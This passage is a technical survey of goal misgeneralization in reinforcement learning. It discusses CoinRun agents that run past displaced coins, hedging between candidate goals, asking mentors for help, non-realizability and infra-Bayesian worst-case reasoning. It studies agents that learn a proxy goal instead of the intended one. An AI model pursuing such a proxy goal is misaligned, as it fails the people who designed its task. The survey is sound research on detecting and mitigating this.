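Each episode gives the learner one equation in the $k$ unknown weights, so $k$ independent equations determine them all. In the original CoinRun, every successful episode gives the same equation, $a + b = 10$, so a hundred thousand levels determine the split between $a$ and $b$ no better than one level does. A single level with the coin elsewhere supplies the missing equation. The learner also avoids two ambiguities that an observer faces. It sees how large the reward is, so it knows the units, and any shaping terms would appear in its reward at each step.

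But this describes a learner that starts with the right list of features, keeps a record of its payoffs and solves for the weights, none of which PPO does.

### Training that adjusts behaviour directly

Alex Turner raises this objection in his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO, adjusts an agent's behaviour, and the agent need not infer or represent any reward along the way. A typical update to the network's weights $\theta$ has the form

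$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_t A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t),$$

where $A_t$ is how much better the move $a_t$ turned out than the critic had estimated. The reward matters only through $A_t$.

A policy-gradient learner needs more than one visit to a displaced coin, whereas a learner that solved equations would need only one. Suppose the coin is on the left of the corridor, reaching it earns a reward of 10, nothing else is rewarded, and earlier training has left the agent going left with probability $p$. If a single score in the network sets $p$ through the logistic function, the expected gradient towards going left is $10\,p\,(1-p)$. This is 2.5 for an agent that goes each way half the time, but about 0.01, or 250 times smaller, for one that goes left once in a thousand episodes.

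The sum in the update also covers only the situations the agent visited. If the policy were a table with a separate entry for every screen, training would leave the entries for displaced coins at their starting values. A neural network uses the same weights for every screen, so training on familiar levels also changes its moves on unfamiliar ones, in a direction that depends on its inductive bias. The policy in unvisited situations therefore stays undetermined, and it may be misleading to picture the agent as holding a wrong belief about the reward.

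Despite this objection, part of the identifiability argument still holds. If reaching the coin and reaching the wall are always rewarded together, no training method can tell from the rewards alone which one is the goal, whether or not the method infers anything. When some levels do separate the two, the theory shows only that a learner could find the right answer, so experiments are needed to find out whether PPO will.

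### Hedging between goals

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, ask how a learner should act in situations that its training left open. They argue that limited training turns even a fully observed game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which the agent can't see everything that matters, such as a card game with hidden hands. The screen may show everything relevant, but the learner doesn't yet know how to interpret all of it.

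Their example is a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can follow a hand-drawn map. In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so ordinary training favours the map. In a new zoo it may misread the map, and if it does so more than 5% of the time, looking through the windows would have worked better.

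The formal version starts with a prior distribution over possible environments $\mathcal{M}$. The training evidence $\mathcal{D}$ narrows this to a posterior, $\mathcal{P}(\mathcal{M}\mid\mathcal{D})$. In what Ghosh and colleagues call the epistemic POMDP, each episode begins by drawing one environment from the posterior and keeping it fixed, without showing the agent which one it is. If the true environment really did come from the prior, then for every policy $\pi$

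$$J_{\text{epistemic}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)\mid \mathcal{D}\big],$$

where $J$ is expected return. The best policy in the epistemic POMDP is therefore the best available bet for the test.

In this scheme, each possible goal corresponds to an environment with the same levels but a different reward. The original CoinRun levels are equally likely whether the agent is rewarded for reaching the coin or the wall, so training on them doesn't change the prior odds between the two goals.

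Suppose a learner with even odds enters a level where the coin is off the direct route. The reward is 10 and the discount factor is 0.99. The learner can go by way of the coin, reaching it at step 20 and the wall at step 45, or it can go straight to the wall and arrive at step 40. In this version of the game, touching the wall ends the episode, and touching the coin ends it only if the coin carries the reward. (Real CoinRun levels, as Cobbe and colleagues designed them, end when the character dies, takes the coin or has used 1,000 steps.)

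| Route | Return if the coin pays | Return if the wall pays | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| By way of the coin | 8.18 | 6.36 | 7.27 |
| Straight to the wall | 0 | 6.69 | 3.34 |

The detour lowers the return by 0.33 if the reward is at the wall and raises it by 8.18 if the reward is at the coin. The direct route is better only if the learner thinks the probability that the coin is rewarded is below about 4%. Even if reaching the wall did not end the episode, going there first would be worse than taking the detour. A learner that found no reward at the wall and walked the 25 steps back would reach the coin at step 65, and its average return would be 5.95.

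Hedging takes little extra effort here, but training on the original levels gives an agent no reason to learn it. The coin is next to the wall on those levels, so a policy that would hedge gets the same reward as any other good policy. Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated the same problem with pictures of clothing. An agent had to name the item in a picture, lost a point for each wrong answer, and kept guessing at the same picture until it was right. They trained it with DQN, a standard algorithm that learns a value for each action. When the agent's first guess about a new picture was wrong, it repeated that guess at every step. A version that ruled out its failed guesses did better on new pictures, although both had performed equally well in training.

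An agent without memory can't rule out labels it has already tried, so its best strategy is to guess at random, choosing each label with probability proportional to the square root of its posterior probability. If two labels have posterior probabilities of 90% and 10%, the agent should guess them 75% and 25% of the time. It then makes 0.6 wrong guesses on average, whereas an agent that always guesses the likelier label has a 10% chance of being wrong forever. The right amount of randomness depends on what the agent is unsure of, and Ghosh and colleagues prove that general-purpose methods for making policies more random can fail badly.

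LEEP trains four policies with PPO, each on its own random resample of the training levels. A penalty keeps each policy close to a combined policy, which gives each move the highest probability that any of the four gives it, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. With 200 training levels per game, LEEP scored higher than PPO on new levels of the Procgen games Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same on BigFish. With only 50 training levels of Maze, PPO's score on new levels fell during training until it was worse than a random policy's, which did not happen with LEEP.

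LEEP would probably not have prevented the failure in CoinRun. Resampling levels that all have the coin at the end leaves it there, so the goal would be equally ambiguous for all four policies. CoinRun agents trained from different seeds also resolve this ambiguity in the same way. A learner can use the theory to weigh candidate goals once it has a list of them.

A learner can also pick up cautious behaviour by imitation. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) recorded people playing Maze and Heist, some with the full screen visible and others with part of it masked, and trained networks to copy them. The networks that copied players with masked screens generalized better. Presumably those players had to search, and searching also helps a network in a maze it can't read well.

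### Two reward functions and a human choice

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tried to produce the list of candidate goals automatically. Their program, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), looks for several models that fit the same data in different ways, as the method in *Evading the Simplicity Bias* does. An agent first trained on ordinary levels, which gave ACE examples of screens with and without reward. The agent then explored 50 levels with displaced coins, moving mainly right and receiving no reward, and saved the screens from the first 50 steps of each level. ACE compared the two sets of screens and produced two reward functions, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

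The researchers trained a "prudent" agent on the average of these two functions, equivalent to the even odds in the hedging example. For the other agent, a person could choose between the functions by looking at one high-scoring screen for each, a choice that takes one bit of information. That agent then trained on the chosen function for 100,000 steps. All the agents played 50,000 new levels with randomly placed coins.

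| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both reward functions | 65.42% |
| ACE, after the human choice | 71.70% |

The first row shows how many coins an agent collects by accident. Armstrong and colleagues think the standard agent's extra 3.63 percentage points may come only from dodging monsters and lava. The final ACE agent seems to have pursued the coin. In one level, the standard agent passed the coin and kept jumping against the end wall, while the ACE agent went back for the coin.

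The paper's claim to have solved the CoinRun challenge is too strong. The best agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins, and without a comparison agent trained on the true reward in these levels, it is hard to tell how many coins an agent could have reached. ACE is also proprietary, which makes the result difficult to check. The researchers emphasize that the agent got no reward information in the new levels, but it did get screens with displaced coins, which the original training lacked, and a person told it which goal was right.

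Even so, the result fits underspecification well. Both reward functions were consistent with the ordinary levels, and one bit of information was enough to choose between them. If the original reward had been wrong, the training examples would have favored the wrong function. If the network had been unable to represent the coin, choosing the coin function would not have changed where the agent went.

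### Questions about neglected features

Robots that learn an explicit reward function from people can use identifiability more directly than PPO can. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider a person who shows a robot arm how to carry a cup of coffee. They model the probability of a demonstrated path $\tau$ as

$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big),$$

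where $\phi_i$ is a feature such as distance from a laptop, $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about it, and $\beta_i$ is how much attention they paid to it while demonstrating. Only the product $\beta_i\theta_i$ affects the path. If it is near zero, the robot can't tell whether the person is indifferent to the laptop or was busy keeping the cup upright.

The robot looks for features that varied widely between demonstrations, names one it is uncertain about, and asks for new demonstrations with that feature in mind. In a study with 12 people, the learned reward improved by an average of 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward got slightly worse when the robot asked for more demonstrations without an explanation (by 0.018) or after showing what it had learned so far (by 0.016).

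A second paper, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), has the robot offer two possible paths and ask which is better. The robot keeps what it learned about well-demonstrated features, discards what it seemed to have learned about neglected ones, and chooses the questions that should reduce its uncertainty most. In simulation, this recovered the reward better than the standard method, by 13.0% on average after five questions and by 30.8% in the best case. Telling people which feature to attend to also helped in a 12-person study. In the simulations with one neglected feature, however, the benefit of that instruction peaked early and then declined, because answers about one feature don't show how to balance it against the others.

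This way of finding gaps would miss the one in CoinRun, because it flags features that vary too much and the coin was always at the end of the level. A robot taught only in such levels could easily infer from this that the teacher cared about the end of the level.

### Asking an expert for help

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* acknowledges that its remedy may need different assumptions if no level available before deployment separates the goals, and points to work on agents that ask for help after deployment. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one agent with PPO on the usual levels and an "expert" on levels with displaced coins. They then tested the first agent on 1,000 levels with displaced coins, where it could hand over any step to the expert.

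The difficulty is deciding when to ask for help. Five of the methods had the agent ask when it seemed unsure of its next move, for example when its most probable move still had a low probability. With all five, the agent got more coins than it did alone, even when it asked very rarely. But it mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin, and seldom when it came across the coin on the way.

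A policy can be confident in its action even when its designer's goal is unclear. An agent that runs right whether or not a coin is in view has no reason to hesitate when a coin appears in the middle of the level. It hesitates at the wall because events there stop following the familiar sequence.

With two other methods, the agent asked the expert for help when the screen, or its internal representation of the screen, looked unusual compared with training. These did better than the five methods based on the agent's moves, but only about as well as asking at random moments. Random requests also did significantly better than those five. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests work because they bring in the expert before the agent has passed the coin.

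To find out how much better asking for help could work, the researchers trained programs on the test levels themselves to decide when to call the expert. A program given the raw screen called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. One given only the agent's internal features called the expert 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. Both programs collected far more coins than any of the other methods, and more than the expert playing alone.

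The difference suggests that the agent's features omitted the coin, even though the coin was the only source of reward throughout training. This roughly fits Turner's claim that policy-gradient training need not produce a representation of the reward. But the evidence is indirect. The features apparently came from a layer near the network's output, while Hilton and colleagues found the coin feature in a much earlier layer of their CoinRun agent. The agent in this study may also have detected coins in an earlier layer and then dropped the information.

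The improvement from asking is also weak evidence about the agent's goal, because the agent didn't learn from the expert. It used the expert's moves and then went back to its own policy.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) followed this up by testing 23 methods in 19 environments. Asking at random, with the frequency tuned in simulated tests, was again surprisingly hard to beat, and no method came first in more than three environments. Among programs trained to choose when to ask, those that received the raw observation did better in 15 of the 19 environments than those limited to the agent's internal features or move probabilities. The paper's version of CoinRun changes the difficulty of the levels but leaves the coin at the end, so these results concern failures of skill more than mistaken goals.

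Asking for help has theoretical guarantees under certain conditions. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent for which some mistakes are irreparable. In general, such an agent must either keep asking its mentor forever or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable in the standard sense, both the rate of questions and the agent's shortfall compared with the mentor can shrink towards zero. In the follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent acts alone in states close to those it has already asked about, and asks otherwise.

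The rule depends on a good measure of closeness. In CoinRun, a displaced coin changes only a few pixels, which Trinh and colleagues suggest may be why checking raw screens for anomalies helped so little. Most simple measures would count the level that separates the coin from the wall as familiar.

### Feedback from a language model

A language model can supply candidate goals from general knowledge. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to supervise a mouse in the Procgen maze, with the cheese somewhere in an upper-right region. They paused training after two thirds of its 75 million steps and gave the model a description of the game and 300 of the mouse's runs. In 80% of their queries, the output included the observation that the mouse could not distinguish the cheese from its location and a suggestion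 to move the cheese.

The researchers assumed that a designer might be unable to change the training mazes or to compute the reward in new ones. They therefore used mazes with the cheese placed anywhere only to collect 158 more runs, which they arranged in 1,800 pairs. GPT-4 chose the better run in each pair. It chose the second run more often than the first (56% against 43%), so the researchers asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the answers. They trained a reward model to predict these preferences, then used it in place of the game's own reward for the rest of the mouse's training on the original mazes.

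Nait El Barj and Sautory compared training on the new reward with ordinary training for ten sizes of region. The new reward improved the mouse's score on mazes with the cheese placed anywhere for seven of the sizes, most of all size 4, and made no difference for the other three. For those seven sizes, some training mazes already had the cheese outside the corner. They attribute the improvement to the learned reward, which penalizes the mouse for going to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere.

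With a region of size 1, there was no improvement. The reward model had learned from runs in which the cheese and the corner were apart, so it contained information that the mouse had never received from the game's reward. But the mouse went back to mazes where the cheese was always in the corner, so it could not benefit from this information.

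## When the learner cannot represent the truth

The remedies in the last section all needed either a set of candidate goals that included the right one or an expert who already knew it. Under non-realizability, the right goal is not among the learner's candidates. This learner fails differently from one that has the right goal among its candidates but lacks the evidence to identify it.

Suppose a coin lands heads 45% of the time, but a learner considers only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 20% or that it is 60%. After each toss, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between the hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the result. A head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 0.6/0.2 = 3, and a tail multiplies them by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. On average, each toss changes the logarithm of the odds by

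$$0.45\ln 3 + 0.55\ln 0.5 \approx 0.113.$$

This adds up quickly. After 100 tosses with 45 heads, the odds have moved towards 60% by a factor of about 82,000, although that hypothesis is false. The same figure comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the coin and each hypothesis. For a true chance $p$ and a hypothesis $q$, it is

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

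which is 0.046 for the 60% hypothesis and 0.159 for the 20% one. The difference is 0.113, and belief settles on the hypothesis with the smaller divergence.

Two hypotheses can give the same probability to everything that happens in training, as "the coin gives the reward" and "the wall gives the reward" do on the original CoinRun levels. Every likelihood ratio is then 1, so the odds stay at their prior value. More data of the same kind leaves the CoinRun learner as unsure as before, whereas it makes the coin-tossing learner more confident in a false hypothesis. The CoinRun learner needs a new kind of level to tell its hypotheses apart. No number of tosses can lead the coin-tossing learner to 45% unless it has a longer list of hypotheses.

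### The nearest wrong hypothesis

The statistician Robert Berk proved in 1966 that, under certain conditions, a Bayesian learner whose hypotheses are all wrong comes to believe whichever are nearest to the truth in this sense. Statisticians often call the nearest one the pseudo-truth. It is the nearest for prediction, but it is not always good to act on. If the learner can bet one point on either side of the coin at even stakes, believing the 60% hypothesis leads it to bet on heads and lose 0.1 points per toss on average. The 20% hypothesis is further from the truth, but a learner who believed it would bet on tails and win 0.1 points per toss on average.

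The learner's belief may not even reach the pseudo-truth. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) demonstrate this with a simple regression problem in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. For each data point, they tossed a fair coin. On heads, they drew $x$ at random between −1 and 1 and set $y$ to random noise around zero. On tails, they set both to exactly 0. The learner could fit polynomials up to degree 50 but wrongly assumed that the noise was equally large everywhere. The best model in its class was the flat line $y = 0$.

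With 100 data points, the learner instead fitted a needlessly complicated curve and predicted badly. In further experiments, its belief shifted to increasingly complex models as the data grew. The points at (0, 0) caused the problem, even though they lie exactly on the right line. When the learner trained only on the other points, for which its assumption about noise was correct, it did very well.

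To fix this, Grünwald and van Ommen raise the likelihood to a power $\eta$, usually below 1, so that each observation counts for less. Their method for setting $\eta$ from the data gave about 0.4 in this problem, and the predictions became good again. This would not help with underspecification, where the likelihood ratio is 1, because 1 raised to any power is still 1.

### Guarantees relative to the best in the class

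A learner with no true hypothesis can still try to do nearly as well as the best policy available to it. If $\Phi$ is the set of policies it can represent, a best-in-class guarantee for the training levels says that the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$V(\hat\pi;\Lambda_{\text{train}}) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi\in\Phi} V(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{train}}) - \varepsilon.$$

Theorists call such guarantees agnostic, and *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes them as the usual response to non-realizability. In the betting example, a learner that compared the winnings from "always heads" and "always tails" would soon settle on tails, even though both its hypotheses about the coin were false.

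These guarantees are hard to obtain. Kosoy and Pathak note that even in supervised learning, where every example comes with the right answer, some problems that are easy when the class contains the truth become computationally intractable when it may not. In reinforcement learning, agnostic learning usually also requires an impractical amount of experience.

Even a perfect best-in-class guarantee would not have helped in CoinRun. Because the coin is at the end of every training level, the policy that seeks the coin and the policy that seeks the end both achieve the maximum return, so both satisfy the inequality with $\varepsilon = 0$. The guarantee concerns returns on the training levels, and the two policies differ only on other levels. Even with a richer class of policies, these two would still have equal returns in training.

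A guarantee could cover displaced coins if the agent kept receiving rewards and learning after the shift, because it would then lose reward by running past coins. But the experimenters tested CoinRun agents with frozen weights. The Tree Gridworld agent never stopped learning, and it eventually corrected itself when the trees could grow back.

### Agents inside the world they model

Much of the interest in non-realizability comes from work on agents that operate in the real world. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant contrast these with agents that are separate from their environment and larger than it. Such an agent can hold an exact model of its environment, or a model of every possibility if it is unsure how the environment works. An agent that is part of its environment can't do this in any straightforward way. An exact model of the world would have to include the agent,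 so the agent's model of itself would need to be as big as the whole agent.

The argument from size is inconclusive by itself, because a description can be much shorter than the thing it describes. A program can even print its own complete source code. The case is stronger when the environment contains other learners. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one of them wins if the coins match. Suppose they play repeatedly, and each assumes that the other shows heads with some fixed frequency and tries to learn it. A player who is learning doesn't show heads with a fixed frequency, so neither player's hypotheses include the opponent they actually face.

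Enlarging the class doesn't easily solve this, because a strategy that does well against everything in the larger class may again lie outside it. Kosoy and Pathak say that finding a natural class that contains its own learner, which they call the grain of truth problem, remains an open problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes the same difficulty for AIXI, an idealized Bayesian agent that considers every environment whose probabilities a program could approximate from below. AIXI itself is too complex to belong to that class, so an environment that contains another AIXI may fall outside it too. In that case, theorems that assume the environment is in the class no longer apply.

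None of this explains why an agent runs past a coin. The enemies in CoinRun don't learn from the player's behavior, and a network trained with PPO doesn't need a complete model of itself or the game to turn towards a coin. Realizability in these games depends on whether the network can represent a good policy, which is a much weaker requirement than representing the world.

### Hypotheses that leave some things open

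Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for learners that can't describe their whole environment. Each hypothesis describes only part of the environment, so it allows a set of probability distributions over the outcomes of each action instead of a single one. The learner judges an action by its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set. The set represents Knightian uncertainty, in which the learner has no basis for assigning probabilities.

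Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities are a fairly good description of its own movements and the objects it handles. The people around it are harder to predict and may react to what it did earlier, so a hypothesis can specify only a range for their behaviour.

The simplest version is a repeated choice between options with unknown payoffs, which statisticians call a bandit problem. Kosoy introduced it in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024). In each of $T$ rounds, the learner picks an option $x$. An adversary then picks any distribution that the true hypothesis $h^*$ allows for $x$, and the learner sees an outcome drawn from it. The best reward per round that someone who knew $h^*$ could guarantee is

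$$V^* = \max_x \min_{P\in h^*(x)} \mathbb{E}_P[r].$$

The learner's regret is $T V^*$ minus its expected total reward. The learner learns successfully if its regret grows more slowly than $T$.

This weakens the realizability assumption without removing it, since what at least one hypothesis specifies about the environment must still be true. In return, the learner no longer aims to find the best option for the actual environment. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent on two options whose chances of a reward could change every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for one and 0.4 and 0.8 for the other. The infra-Bayesian agent always takes the option with the higher minimum, which guarantees it an average of at least 0.4. It doesn't switch even if the other option gives rewards more often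 for a long time, because an adversary could be making that option look attractive.

In another test, one option gave a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%. In "risky" worlds, the 70% option also carried a chance of losing 1,000 points. When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that initially gave risk a probability of 1% suffered a catastrophe in 65% of runs. The infra-Bayesian agent, which left the probability of risk unspecified, suffered one in 4% of runs, and a Bayesian agent with the correct prior did just as well. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to a median regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for the Bayesian agent.

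Aryal and colleagues motivate their work with non-realizability, but this experiment mainly shows the danger of a bad prior. The Bayesian agent's hypotheses included risky worlds, but it wrongly assigned them very low probability. The agent also handles only small problems with no changing state, which are much simpler than learning a game from pixels.

The theory has similar limits. Appel and Kosoy prove regret bounds for reinforcement learning with a small number of states, but their algorithm isn't computationally efficient. Kosoy and Pathak give an efficient algorithm, with regret that grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, for a special case in which rewards and constraints are linear. They also show that several small generalizations of this problem are NP-hard, so efficient algorithms for them are unlikely to exist.

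### Could the networks have learned the right behaviour?

If a network can't represent the intended behaviour, it won't learn it, however the designer arranges the levels. This was not the problem in CoinRun. When Langosco and colleagues displaced the coin in 2% of training levels, the same kind of network learned to miss it far less often. The original agent could therefore have had the same weights as those agents. These weights would probably also have scored well in the original training, because the other 98% of levels still had the coin at the end. The original training therefore had at least two good solutions, and it produced the one that ignored the coin.

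The same argument applies to the mazes in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, where agents with the same type of network did far better when they trained only on distinguishing levels.

The argument shows that the network could represent much better behaviour, but not that it could play perfectly. It is also weaker for the partner-following agent, because a similar agent learned to manage without a partner only in an easier world. The network may not have been able to do the same among obstacles with five spheres, although noticing repeated penalties and no longer following a bad partner would have required much less.

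### Invisible lines and small networks

The yellow-line mazes are the best case for non-realizability in these experiments, because shrinking the images for the agent sometimes erased the objects. Ramanauskas and Şimşek examined 100 random levels and found that the line disappeared completely in about half of them, and the gem in about a fifth.

The network receives the same input from two mazes that differ only in the position of an invisible line, and it has no memory of where it has been, so no setting of its weights can produce the best route in both. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agent may have learned a rule such as "follow the left wall" for finding a goal it can't see.

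The invisible lines also weaken the evidence that Langosco and colleagues' agent preferred colour to shape. Suppose an agent has no preference between the gem and the line. It goes to whichever it can see, and is equally likely to reach either first when it can see both or neither. Since the gem is visible about 80% of the time and the line about 50%, the agent would reach the gem first in about

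$$0.5 + \frac{0.8-0.5}{2} = 65\%$$

of levels. The agent actually chose the gem 89% of the time, so visibility probably explains only part of the result. The task was also underspecified without invisible lines, since agents in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simplified mazes still had different preferences depending on the seed.

A network's limits can also make a proxy the best policy it can represent. Suppose a network is too small to recognize cheese, and the cheese is in the corner in 90% of mazes. Going to the corner finds the cheese in those mazes, and no other policy the network can represent does nearly as well. A best-in-class guarantee would favour this policy, and no other policy would tie with it. Placing the cheese elsewhere more often would lower the network's score without teaching it to find cheese.

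Langosco and colleagues cite Singh and others, who noted in 2010 that agents with limited experience or computation often earn more of the true reward when they train on a proxy reward. Of these two limits, only limited computation resembles non-realizability, because more training can make up for limited experience.

### Observers with a wrong model of planning

Non-realizability can also mislead people who try to infer a trained agent's goal from its behaviour. If the agent plans in a way the observer's assumptions rule out, the observer may become very confident in the wrong goal.

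For example, suppose an agent values a coin at 10 and a wall at 3, with a discount factor of 0.9. The coin is 20 steps away, the wall is 5 steps away in the other direction, and the agent has time to reach only one of them. After discounting, the coin is worth $10\times0.9^{20}\approx1.2$ and the wall $3\times0.9^{5}\approx1.8$, so the agent goes to the wall. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.99 would conclude that the agent values the wall at least 86% as much as the coin, when the true figure is 30%. More observations of the same choice would not correct this error.

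In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) find that very mild errors in such an assumption can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. "Misspecification" here refers to the observer's model of behaviour, not to a badly written reward. An earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), set out to describe exactly which wrong assumptions each inference method can tolerate.

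In the corridor from the discussion of inverse reinforcement learning, a small change in the agent's behaviour can shift the observer's estimate of the reward. The coin is worth $a$ and the right-hand end $10-a$, and the observer's formula has a parameter $T$ that sets how random the agent's choices are. With $T = 1$, the observer estimates $a \approx 7.3$ for an agent that goes to the coin 99% of the time and $a \approx 9.6$ for one that goes there 99.99% of the time. If the formula is slightly wrong about how often an agent slips, the estimate could easily be off by this much.

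These results are a reason to be cautious about statements such as "the agent wants to reach the wall". They don't explain how an agent acquired its goal, because PPO doesn't infer the goal from anyone's behaviour.

### Choosing for the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism and minimax regret both judge a policy by how it does in the worst member of a set of environments. This reasoning applies in much the same way whether the learner can't tell which environment is real because its hypotheses are too coarse, as in the household robot example, or because its training was consistent with more than one of them, as in CoinRun.

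The earlier example of hedging between the coin and the wall illustrates this. The table repeats the discounted returns of its two routes and adds a third world, in which the coin gives −10 points and the wall gives 20. This world also fits the training levels if the agent always touched both during training, since the total is still 10.

| Route | Coin pays 10 | Wall pays 10 | Coin costs 10, wall pays 20 | Lowest return | Largest regret |
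|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By way of the coin | 8.18 | 6.36 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 8.83 |
| Straight to the wall | 0 | 6.69 | 13.38 | 0 | 8.18 |

With only the first two worlds in the set, the detour has the higher minimum return (6.36 against 0) and the smaller maximum regret (0.33 against 8.18). The learner can therefore choose it without deciding how likely each world is. If the third world is added, an agent that maximizes its minimum return would still take the detour, but one that minimizes its maximum regret would go straight to the wall.

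If the set included every split of the 10 points, however extreme, either route could turn out arbitrarily badly. The designer therefore has to exclude some splits, but can't use the training levels to decide which, because every split fits them equally well. Choosing by the worst case thus replaces a prior over goals with a judgement about which goals to consider.

The example of the two identical doors showed that the minimax regret guarantee weakens when no available policy is best in every level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues work out by how much for any restricted set of policies $\Phi$, measuring regret in each level against the best policy in $\Phi$ for that level. The shortfall after the shift is then at most $\varepsilon + g$, where

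$$g = \min_{\pi\in\Phi}\max_{\Lambda} G_\Phi(\pi;\Lambda) \;-\; \min_{\pi\in\Phi} G_\Phi(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}).$$

This is the lowest regret that a policy in $\Phi$ can achieve under the worst mix of levels, minus the lowest regret that a policy in $\Phi$ can achieve under the mix in use.

Suppose that a network cannot avoid losing 0.4 in a maze where the line is invisible but can avoid any loss where it is visible, and that half of the mazes in use have an invisible line. The adversary can choose a maze with an invisible line every time, so $g = 0.4 - 0.2 = 0.2$. The network could lose 0.4 in every maze where the line is visible and still satisfy the guarantee. A limit on what the network can represent in some levels can therefore allow goal misgeneralization in others.

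Choosing for the worst case in a set of possibilities does not protect against a possibility left out of the set. Appel and Kosoy make the related point that approximate models often break down outside particular regions. A distribution shift can take an agent outside those regions.

Continued feedback would help an agent handle some surprises. Kosoy and Pathak's learner doesn't need to learn about options the adversary never uses, because unused options can't reduce the learner's reward. If the adversary starts using one, the learner observes the outcomes and can revise its estimates, as long as one of its hypotheses allows for those outcomes. A CoinRun agent with fixed weights can't make such revisions when it first encounters a displaced coin.
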